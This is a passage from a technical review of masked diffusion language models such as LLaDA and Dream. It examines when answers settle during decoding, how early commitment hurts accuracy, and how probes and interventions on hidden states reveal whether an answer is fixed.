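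The main limitation is that the reserved slot itself makes the models answer earlier. LLaDA-8B filled it 2% of the way through the run and Dream 0.7%, compared with 23% and 42% in their ordinary MATH-500 responses. The tasks also differ, so the slot may not explain the whole change. Still, the test measures the harm from a very early answer in an unusual format, and the harm could be smaller in ordinary text. The reasoning token used for comparison was also matched only on timing. An answer may influence the rest of the text more than a typical word does, so delaying an equally influential reasoning token might help just as much.

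Reserving a slot for the answer doesn't always lower accuracy. Horvitz and colleagues reserved ten positions for the answer at the end of the canvas but decoded in blocks of 32, so the decoder normally couldn't fill them until the last block. LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy was 79.4% with the slot and 76.6% without it. This suggests that the slot is harmless if the decoder can't fill it early.

A second delay experiment, by Li, Yu and colleagues, did not use the reserved slot. They selected 155 problems that LLaDA-8B got wrong with 512 positions and right with 1,024. They reran each one with 512 positions, starting from the point where the model first committed a word or number in the last tenth of the response. For the first 10% of the remaining steps, they blocked the decoder from committing anything in that last tenth. This recovered the correct answer in 67 cases (43.2%). A control that changed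 the order at the same steps without protecting the end of the response recovered it in 47 (30.3%).

The control is essential because every selected run had ended with a wrong answer, so any disturbance could raise accuracy but not lower it. The 13-point difference from the control is the part of the gain that comes from delaying the end. The result supports Yeom and colleagues' conclusion in ordinary text, though only for problems the model was known to be able to solve with more space.

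It is less clear how an early answer does harm. Li, Yu and colleagues found that once the decoder had committed part of the ending, the unfinished positions attended more to that part and less to the start of the reasoning. But when they temporarily stopped those positions from attending to the committed part in 20 problems, one answer became right, another became wrong, and accuracy stayed the same. The early answer may do harm mainly because it can no longer be changed, even if it has little influence on the reasoning, but 20 problems are too few to settle this.

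### When waiting makes the answer worse

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) tested a similar delay on a different kind of task and got the opposite result. LLaDA-8B received 500 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC collection, each with evidence about it, and had to give a verdict of true or false and a short justification for each. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, LLaDA settled on the verdict within the first few steps.

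Devasier then kept the verdict masked until the decoder had committed a given share of the justification:

| Share written before the verdict | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2 |
| 25% | 86.6 |
| 50% | 79.2 |
| 75% | 73.8 |
| 90% | 71.9 |

The model often produced the right verdict early and changed it as the justification grew. This is the same pattern as temporal oscillation, and here the early verdict was better. Accuracy didn't fall at 25%, probably because the first tokens were mostly formatting.

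The difference between the tasks probably explains this. The evidence was already in the prompt, so the model could judge the claim without intermediate results, which a word problem with several steps usually requires. The justification was also limited to about 48 tokens, and its quality strongly affected accuracy. The model's verdicts were 97.1% correct when Devasier gave it human-written justifications, but only 57.3% correct with flawed justifications that it had written to support wrong verdicts.

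The experiment has no control in which a different token is delayed by the same amount, so part of the loss could come from disturbing the usual order. But the results with good and bad justifications make it plausible that the text changed the answer. Delaying the answer therefore helps if the text the model writes first is more reliable than its initial answer, and hurts otherwise.

### Difficult answers often wait without being told to

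Low-confidence remasking gives some protection against early answers, because a token that the model is unsure of stays masked. *Thinking Out of Order* tested how far this protection goes by asking models to print the answer before the reasoning. A left-to-right model then has to answer before it has written any reasoning, while a diffusion model can leave the answer masked and fill it in later.

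The tests included ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems in which the model has to find several numbers in a long passage and combine them with a given formula. Putting the answer first lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, from 91.8% to 29.4%, while LLaDA, a diffusion model, fell from 69.0% to 57.3%. On GSM8K, LLaDA lost only a few percent, but Dream, another diffusion model, lost almost half its accuracy, so not all diffusion models can delay fixing the answer.

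The table shows what LLaDA did when the prompt asked for the answer first. The third column gives the step by which its draft listed nearly all the right numbers from the passage.

| Formula | Answer committed, step of 256 | Numbers listed, step | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10 | 87 | 99% |
| X + Y − Z | 13 | 49 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63 | 63 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203 | 20 | about 1% |

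The answer stayed masked longer when the formula was harder. For the hardest formula, the decoder committed the answer long after the numbers had appeared in the draft. When LLaDA had to commit tokens strictly from left to right, it committed every answer between steps 10 and 13.

However, later answers were not necessarily better. LLaDA answered latest on the formula it almost never got right. On the second formula, by contrast, its confidence was high enough to commit an answer at step 13, before its list of numbers was reliable, and the answer was wrong almost half the time. The researchers attribute this to the answer and the supporting tokens being similarly difficult, which gives the decoder no clear basis for leaving the answer until last.

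On MATH-500, LLaDA completed its answer between steps 49 and 73 of 256 on average (19% to 29% of the run), depending on the difficulty level. This is close to the 23% that Yeom and colleagues measured with the answer printed at the end. The built-in delay therefore seems too weak to prevent early answers on competition problems, wherever the prompt places the answer.

### Skipping the uncertain words

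Order also affects the reasoning itself. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared standard decoding in blocks of 32 tokens with strict left-to-right decoding. Ni, Wang and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and counted how often at least one was correct. The table shows LLaDA's results in percent.

| Benchmark | One attempt, standard | One attempt, left to right | 128 attempts, standard | 128 attempts, left to right |
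|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 | 27.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| HumanEval | 40.5 | 34.5 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| MBPP | 40.7 | 34.9 | 67.1 | 78.7 |

The freer order was slightly better with one attempt per problem, but left-to-right decoding solved more problems on every benchmark with 128. After 1,024 attempts per problem on HumanEval, 21.3% of the problems were solved only from left to right and 0.6% only in the freer order. Lucky guesses can inflate such counts on math problems, but they are unlikely to produce many working programs.

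Ni and colleagues trace the difference to words such as "Therefore," "Thus" and "Since," which the standard decoder often skips and fills in later. Several continuations are usually possible at these words, and a left-to-right decoder has to choose one before going on. A decoder that can choose its own order writes the easier text after them first. That text largely determines which connecting word fits, which lowers the model's uncertainty, so repeated attempts tend to follow the same path.

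This is a milder version of what happens with an early answer, since later text again constrains the reasoning meant to lead to it. It also affects training. When Ni and colleagues had LLaDA generate its practice solutions from left to right during reinforcement learning, GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.6% to 89.1%. With one fixed random order, it rose only to 82.2%. The model trained left to right could still decode several tokens at once.

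Other tasks benefit from a free order. In tests by Horvitz and colleagues, switching from left-to-right to whole-canvas decoding raised the share of small Sudoku puzzles that Dream solved from 17.3% to 61.3%. The same switch lowered its accuracy on GSM8K word problems from 75.0% to 34.1%, partly because of early end tokens. The easiest cell to fill in a Sudoku grid can be anywhere, and a correct digit there makes the others easier, whereas the calculations in a word problem have a more fixed order.

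### Wrong answers that settle early

In the free runs, LLaDA-8B typically filled the answer slot within the first six steps, and 13.3% of its answers were wrong. In the delay test, holding the slot open until the midpoint corrected about a third of those errors, and about 40% of Dream's. Many wrong answers were thus stable only because the decoder had made them permanent. This is a counterexample to the Prophet paper's argument that stopping early is fairly safe because wrong answers usually keep changing until late in the run.

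But Prophet might not have stopped on the same answers. The decoder in the delay test could fill the slot even with modest confidence, and Prophet's high early threshold could have excluded some of the mistakes.

A model can be very confident about a result it hasn't properly worked out. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) shows this with long additions. In 5,274 + 1,726, the first digit of the sum is 7 because a carry from the last column passes through two columns that each add up to nine. A model that uses only nearby columns would write 6. This shortcut nearly always works on ordinary additions, so the model's confidence is usually justified.

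Kim and No gave LLaDA-8B Base 200 additions in which a carry had to pass through 28 columns. When the model first committed the digits it was most confident about, it got 8.5% of the sums wrong. When it worked from right to left, as people do on paper, it made no mistakes. Some of the errors were digits off by one that the model had committed with high confidence while the columns in between were still masked.

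Training a model to match a confidence-based decoder can make it less accurate. In a small model trained only on addition, the error rate on the longest carries was 0.8% with ordinary random masks and 9.2% after training on partly filled answers chosen by confidence. This suggests that removing the mismatch between training and decoding, which He and colleagues blamed for lost answers, can increase errors if the decoder's order is poor.

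In practice, how much accuracy is lost by stopping early depends on the model. Horvitz and colleagues ended the reasoning once the total uncertainty over the reserved answer positions was low enough. On GSM8K, this made LLaDA 1.3 times as fast and lowered its accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6%. Dream became only 1.1 times as fast and lost 3.1 points. At a speed-up of 1.55, their method scored 74.8% and Prophet scored 74.3%.

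Confidence is therefore useful evidence that an answer has settled, but further reasoning could still change it. Stopping early is riskiest for calculations with several dependent steps. On the fact-checking task, however, it would have preserved accuracy that was lost with longer reasoning.

### Reading the printed reasoning

An answer-first response can't be a full account of how the model reached its answer, although people usually read written solutions that way. The answer can't have been based on reasoning text that the decoder committed later. On MATH-500 with 512 positions, the decoder committed 77% of the reasoning in a typical unrestricted LLaDA-8B response after the answer, and the finished text doesn't show this.

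Reasoning generated after the answer is fixed can still be correct. Horvitz and colleagues took 1,419 GSM8K training questions that LLaDA had failed, wrote the correct answer into the canvas, and let the model fill in the solution. Two automated judges rated about 40% of these solutions as correct. Training the base model on solutions generated this way improved its accuracy by 14.9 points, about as much as training on human-written solutions.

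The model can also write a convincing case for a wrong answer. When Devasier fixed a false verdict in advance, 56% of the justifications supported it, usually through faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. The other 44% contradicted it and supported the correct verdict. A mismatch between reasoning and answer is therefore a useful warning sign, but agreement is weak evidence that the reasoning came first.

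The simple sums in *Thinking Out of Order* show that even a correct answer may owe little to the text beside it. LLaDA committed the right total around step 10, while its draft didn't list the right numbers until around step 87. It must have found and added them without first writing them down. (The program looked for the list under a heading, so some of the delay could reflect formatting.)

The written reasoning is still useful. LLaDA solved far more GSM8K questions when it could write out the steps, and holding back the answer helped because the model could use what it had written in the meantime. Whether a given solution worked this way depends on the decoder. With blocks of 32 tokens, the reasoning in a long solution normally becomes permanent before the answer. If the decoder doesn't use blocks, one needs the log of commit times to tell which became permanent first.

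The log is limited evidence of when the model settled on an answer. An answer committed at the sixth step has been through six full passes of the model, each with access to the whole question, so it may not be a blind guess. A late commit doesn't prove that the model's prediction was unsettled until then. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that when left-to-right models write their reasoning first, they can also keep writing after their predicted answer has stopped changing.

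## What hidden states and interventions show about when the output is settled

A log of commit times doesn't show when the model first worked out an answer or how easily that answer could still have changed. To find out, several 2026 studies examined the model's internal calculations, or disturbed a run and checked whether the result changed.

In one study, predictions for missing words typically stopped changing within five of 32 steps, but masking some of those words again did the most damage around the middle of the run. In another study, a detector using the model's internal state could often tell stable right answers from stable wrong ones that looked alike from the outside. No published study seems to have done this for questions whose correct answer was later lost.

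### Four meanings of "settled"

| An answer is | if | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | the model's internal state contains it | Train a simple program to read it and check the program on new questions | Whether the model uses it |
| Stable | the top prediction no longer changes | Record every draft to the end of the run | Whether it would change under other conditions |
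| Committed | the decoder has written it for good | Log the commits | Whether the model would still choose it |
| Robust | disturbing the run no longer changes it | Change something, let decoding continue, and compare with a control | Whether another disturbance would change it |

An answer can be predicted, be committed and become robust at different times. In the invented example about pens, the model predicted a 9 that the decoder never committed. In the answer-delay test, the decoder committed LLaDA-8B's answers early, but some changed when the decoder had to wait, so those answers weren't robust.

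Drafts are enough to measure stability, and Lee and colleagues' settling point does this for extracted answers. But drafts can't establish when an answer becomes readable, because they contain only the most probable token at each position. A correct answer may have been readable for many steps before it appears in a draft. Even when the draft is wrong, the right answer could be almost as probable as the one shown, or be present in an earlier layer of the network. Drafts can't establish robustness either, since an answer may stay the same only because nothing in that run disturbed it.

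### Reading the layers

In each pass, LLaDA-8B represents every position as a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state, and updates that list in each of its 32 layers. Normally the model makes predictions only from the last layer's hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from hidden states. They can also apply the model's own output step to an earlier layer's hidden states, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. This second method is called layer-wise reading, or the logit lens.

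Both methods are limited because information can be present without being used. For layer-wise reading, *PatchLens* (2026) also cautions that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first in a middle layer, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, read every layer at each of 64 steps while LLaDA-8B-Instruct answered ten GSM8K questions. The canvas had 128 positions in blocks of 32, the setting in which Wang and colleagues found their largest gap on GSM8K. Early layers predicted little of the final text, but late layers predicted much more, including at positions still masked.

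However, the target was the model's own final text, so if a run loses the correct answer, the token to be predicted is the wrong replacement. Zhong and colleagues also count how often a layer corrects a token and how often it changes one that the previous layer had right to a wrong one. If the target were the true answer, that count would show whether late layers discard right answers.

The final hidden states of consecutive steps were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99 (1 means that two states point in the same direction). The answer could still have changed, because changing one digit would barely affect an average over all the tokens.

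They then fed each step's final hidden state into the next step, which standard decoding doesn't do. With 256 positions and 256 steps, GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.6% to 80.1% when they trained only the new connection, and to 83.5% when they also adapted the original network. They tried four strengths for the connection and report the best, so the smaller gain is uncertain. Like Xia and colleagues' memory, this result suggests that hidden states hold useful information that the committed tokens don't pass on. The accuracy gains alone don't show that the connection preserved correct answers the model would otherwise have lost.

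Whether a token can be read from the hidden states also depends on the layer. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) read hidden states layer by layer for 64 LLaDA samples and 100 Dream samples. Readable tokens appeared abruptly, around layer 26 in LLaDA and layer 22 in Dream. This method could therefore miss an answer that the model had computed in an earlier layer, though a trained probe might still find it.

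### Coarse and exact information

Harry Lu's *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* compares several of these measures in the same runs. Lu hid 40% of the tokens in short passages from Wikipedia and had LLaDA-8B-Base fill them in over 32 steps. Each of the three runs used 1,000 passages to train the probes and 200 to test them, which gave 1,873 masked tokens per test. The probes read only the last layer.

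| What the probe had to identify | Correct at the first step, % | Correct at the last step, % |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9 | 60.2 |
| Broad type, such as number or name | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Exact token | 13.4 | 15.5 |

Coarse labels were much easier to read than exact words, but they did not become readable any earlier. All three rows start close to their final values, probably because 60% of each passage was visible from the beginning. Lu's summary that coarse labels are "recovered earlier" therefore seems too strong.

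The low scores for exact tokens also don't mean that the information was missing. A third of the test tokens never occurred in the probe's training data, and on the others it scored 23.4% at the end. The model's own output layer, which uses the same hidden states, did better. Lu grouped the tokens by when their predictions stopped changing, and the model was right at least about 30% of the time in every group. A probe may therefore fail to find a lost answer that the hidden states still contain.

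Zhou and colleagues studied two broader properties of the text, topic and sentiment. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features, and tracked the features linked to each property. In MDLM, a small model with 124 million parameters, the topic features reached half of their total growth after 2% of the steps, and the sentiment features after 23%. In Dream, neither grew until the last quarter of the run. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment came in the first eighth, while topic was more spread out. The order in which these properties appear depends on the model, so the results don't give a general rule for when an answer should become readable.

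### Confidence also depends on how full the canvas is

LLaDA and Dream don't receive the step number as an input. To test whether the models represent their progress anyway, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, trained probes to predict the share of filled positions from a single token's hidden state. In every layer of LLaDA-1.5, the probes explained more than half of the variation in that share, and the results for Dream were similar.

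To test whether this information affects the output, they computed the average hidden state at 100 levels of progress. During a pass, they subtracted the current level's average from the hidden state and added another level's average. At layer 29 of LLaDA-1.5, a shift toward a fuller canvas made the model more confident, and a shift toward an emptier one made it less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence and altered the predictions only about half as much.

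The model's confidence therefore depends partly on how finished the text appears, even when the question and the text stay the same. This is a problem for confidence-based stopping rules such as Prophet and SchED, especially since their thresholds also fall during the run. It's not clear how large the problem is in practice, because Rulli and colleagues measured how the predictions changed, not whether answers became right or wrong.

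Lu's runs also suggest that confidence late in denoising should be treated with caution. At the last step, confidence averaged 0.877 for right tokens and 0.819 for wrong ones, so it still helped to separate them, but it was far too high for both. The calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.034 at the first step to 0.415 at the last.

When Rulli and colleagues made the same kind of change at layer 6, later layers mostly undid it. A change that has no effect on the output therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the altered information, because the model may have restored it from the rest of the text.

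### Disturbing the run

To test robustness, Lu re-masked 20% of the filled positions at a chosen step and let decoding continue. Re-masking near the start lowered final accuracy by about one point. The loss was largest between steps 15 and 18, at about 11 points.

Most predictions had stopped changing long before that. On average, the last change came at step 3.4 for numbers, 4.1 for nouns and 5.0 for punctuation. Lu calls this last change "commitment", but the term refers to the prediction becoming stable, not to the decoder's commits. So a prediction that had been stable for ten steps could still be lost if the decoder had to make it again.

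At the peak, the re-masked words themselves accounted for 10.92 of the 10.96 points lost. But 2.96 of the 3.13 points lost at step 2 were in positions that Lu hadn't re-masked, so early disturbances spread to other words while later ones stayed local.

The peak is puzzlingly large. Lu re-masked no more than about a fifth of the words, and the model had probably been right about between one and two thirds of them. Losing every correct word would therefore have caused a drop of at most about 13 points. The drop was 11 points, so most of those words were never restored, although the text around them was intact. How the decoder refilled the gaps in the remaining steps may partly explain this. The small effect near the start is less surprising, since few positions had been filled by then.

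*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) added random noise to the model's representation of the prompt, rather than to the draft, during a short window of steps. It did this for 100 prompts, with the window at different points in the run. It then compared the responses with undisturbed ones, using the similarity of sentence embeddings to measure changes in meaning and the overlap of word sequences to measure changes in wording. Early noise changed the meaning much more than late noise, which mainly affected the wording.

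This fits Lu's finding that early disturbances spread further. But late in denoising, the decoder has already committed most of the tokens, so the result may show only that committed tokens do not change. Testing robustness separately would require keeping the answer masked while adding the noise.

The scores are also poorly suited to math answers. If only one number in a solution changed, from 25 to 2, both scores would show a very small change. The researchers later used early noise to get more varied responses, raising LLaDA's score for variety of meaning on open-ended prompts from 25.8 to 36.0. They report that accuracy on reasoning tests stayed competitive, so different wording or a different approach doesn't necessarily mean a different answer.

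### Stable right answers and stable wrong ones

*LOCKR* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) is the study closest to the question of lost answers. It used DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.0-mini on sets of about 100,000 math questions, with 32 steps and a canvas of 256 positions. It counted an answer as locked in if the answer was the same in nine consecutive readings up to the midpoint of the run.

To test whether hidden states contain information that the outputs don't, they paired each locked-in wrong answer with a locked-in right one that nearly matched it on 18 output statistics, including confidence, entropy and the number of times the answer had changed. This gave between 13,376 and 25,064 pairs per setting. They then trained detectors to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The detector scores in the table are the percent chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random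 right one, so guessing would score 50.

| Model and question set | Runs locked in on a wrong answer, % | Best detector using outputs | Detector using hidden states | Accuracy before and after repair, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, MetaMathQA | 14.9 | 62.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 → 82.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, Orca-Math | 20.6 | 64.9 | 80.5 | 70.3 → 74.5 |
| DiffusionGemma, NuminaMath | 36.2 | 62.4 | 77.3 | 37.6 → 41.8 |
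| LLaDA2.0-mini, MetaMathQA | 59.8 | 56.3 | 83.9 | 42.9 → 48.3 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini, Orca-Math | 60.5 | 56.1 | 78.7 | 40.5 → 42.7 |

Hidden states contain information about correctness that these output statistics miss. But the comparison exaggerates the practical advantage of using hidden states, because the pairing removed most of the differences that an output-based detector could have used.

The detector may also be responding to hard questions rather than wrong answers. Each question had only one run, so the two answers in a pair always came from different questions, and pairing them by confidence doesn't guarantee that the questions were equally hard.

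The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, which explains why so many answers locked in early. LLaDA2.0-mini had 32 steps for eight blocks, so it would normally finish the first block, where the answer is, by about step 4. About 98% of its MetaMathQA answers were locked in at the midpoint. Most of those answers had probably already been committed, so their stability is weak evidence of what the model would still have predicted.

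To repair answers that the detector flagged as high risk, Zhao and colleagues went back to eight saved drafts, masked part of the answer region again and let the model continue from each. They then chose one of the continuations, also using hidden states. On the paired questions, between a quarter and almost half of the locked-in wrong answers had at least one correct continuation among the eight. This is an upper limit, since eight attempts give more room for luck and the correct continuation still has to be chosen. Even so, many wrong answers that had been stable for a long time were not robust.

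*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha et al., 2026) controls for question difficulty by comparing passing and failing attempts at the same programming task. Across six diffusion models for code, a simple probe of the hidden states at the best layer ranked a passing attempt above a failing one between 68% and 82% of the time. In a separate test with DiffuCoder-7B, the probe scored 84.2% and token entropy scored 83.8%, so the hidden states added almost nothing beyond entropy. That test had only 95 attempts at 19 tasks.

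They also tried to use what the probe had found. During generation, they shifted DiffuCoder's hidden states in the direction that separates passing from failing programs:

| Change to the hidden states | Programs that passed, % |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3 |
| Random directions | 42.9 |
| Toward "passing" | 38.8 |
| Toward "failing" | 29.8 |

The shift toward "passing" made the programs slightly worse. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse to repair code, because failing programs have different faults that need different edits. The same could apply to math, where a detector that correctly flags an answer of 1 as wrong may not contain the information that the right answer is 2.

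There is better evidence that models use hidden states at positions that are still masked. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) trained small puzzle-solving models in which masked positions couldn't exchange information with each other. Their accuracy was 68.1% on Sudoku, compared with 80.2% for a standard model, and 71.5% on a type of logic puzzle, compared with 96.9%. The models evidently benefit from working on several unknowns together. The answer and the reasoning may therefore influence each other while both are still provisional.

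### Does a lost answer survive inside the model?

None of these studies separates right answers that last from those the model later loses. Zhao and colleagues label answers at the midpoint and compare the right ones only with the wrong ones, so their right answers can include some that the model later lost.

Standard LLaDA keeps no hidden states between steps, so a lost answer can be present in later hidden states only if the model works it out again from the question and the canvas, then predicts something else. In the lemonade example, the canvas at step 62 contained a wrong hourly cost. The middle layers may still have computed the correct profit of $2 before later layers switched to an answer based on the wrong cost, or the model may simply have subtracted $3 from $4 without computing the correct profit at all.

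Reading the layers could show whether the right answer is present. To show that it is usable, researchers would need activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one pass into another and checks whether the output changes. This works in diffusion models. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, hid the name a factual question was about, so LLaDA-8B could no longer recall the fact. Restoring the hidden states of layers 0 to 8 from an intact pass recovered 94% of the lost probability. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) located two places that matter for recalling facts in four such models: the early and middle layers at the name, and the upper layers at the answer position.

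*Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a small exploratory test that copied hidden states from lightly masked texts into heavily masked ones. The test used existing translations rather than answers the model was generating.

Work on left-to-right models is a closer template. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes hidden states from a written-out solution and inserts them into a second run that has to answer the same question directly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same method with LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It includes solutions that ended in a wrong answer, because a state from such a solution can still produce the right one.

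For lost answers in LLaDA, the experiment could work like this:

1. Record runs on GSM8K with 128 positions and blocks of 32, where lost answers are common. Keep those in which the right answer lasted for several steps before a wrong one replaced it, which excludes many lucky guesses.
2. At each layer, compare the probability of the right answer just before and just after the change. Also track other plausible numbers, such as the results of different calculations with the same quantities.
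3. Copy the hidden states at the answer positions from just after the change into a pass that contains the question but no reasoning. Use only questions that this second pass gets wrong without help, and count how often the right answer appears.
4. Repeat the copying with runs that never had the right answer, and with runs in which one wrong answer replaced another.

The runs that never had the right answer would show how often copying produces it by chance, provided the questions are similarly difficult. The runs that switched between wrong answers would show whether an earlier prediction remains readable even when it was wrong. Copying states from before the change would help check the method, but it couldn't settle the question, because those states already led to the right prediction.

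If copying the hidden states produced the right answer more often than in the comparison runs, the model would still be computing that answer after its prediction had changed. A decoder might then be able to recover it from the current step. If the answer could be read from the states but copying them never produced it, the result would resemble Miglani and colleagues' finding for code, and a detector would be more useful than a repair. If neither test found the right answer, it would be available only from earlier drafts, which voting across steps uses.

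If copying the hidden states never restored the right profit, correcting the wrong committed token would help explain why. If changing the hourly cost back to $2 did restore it, the model had probably just followed the text on the canvas.
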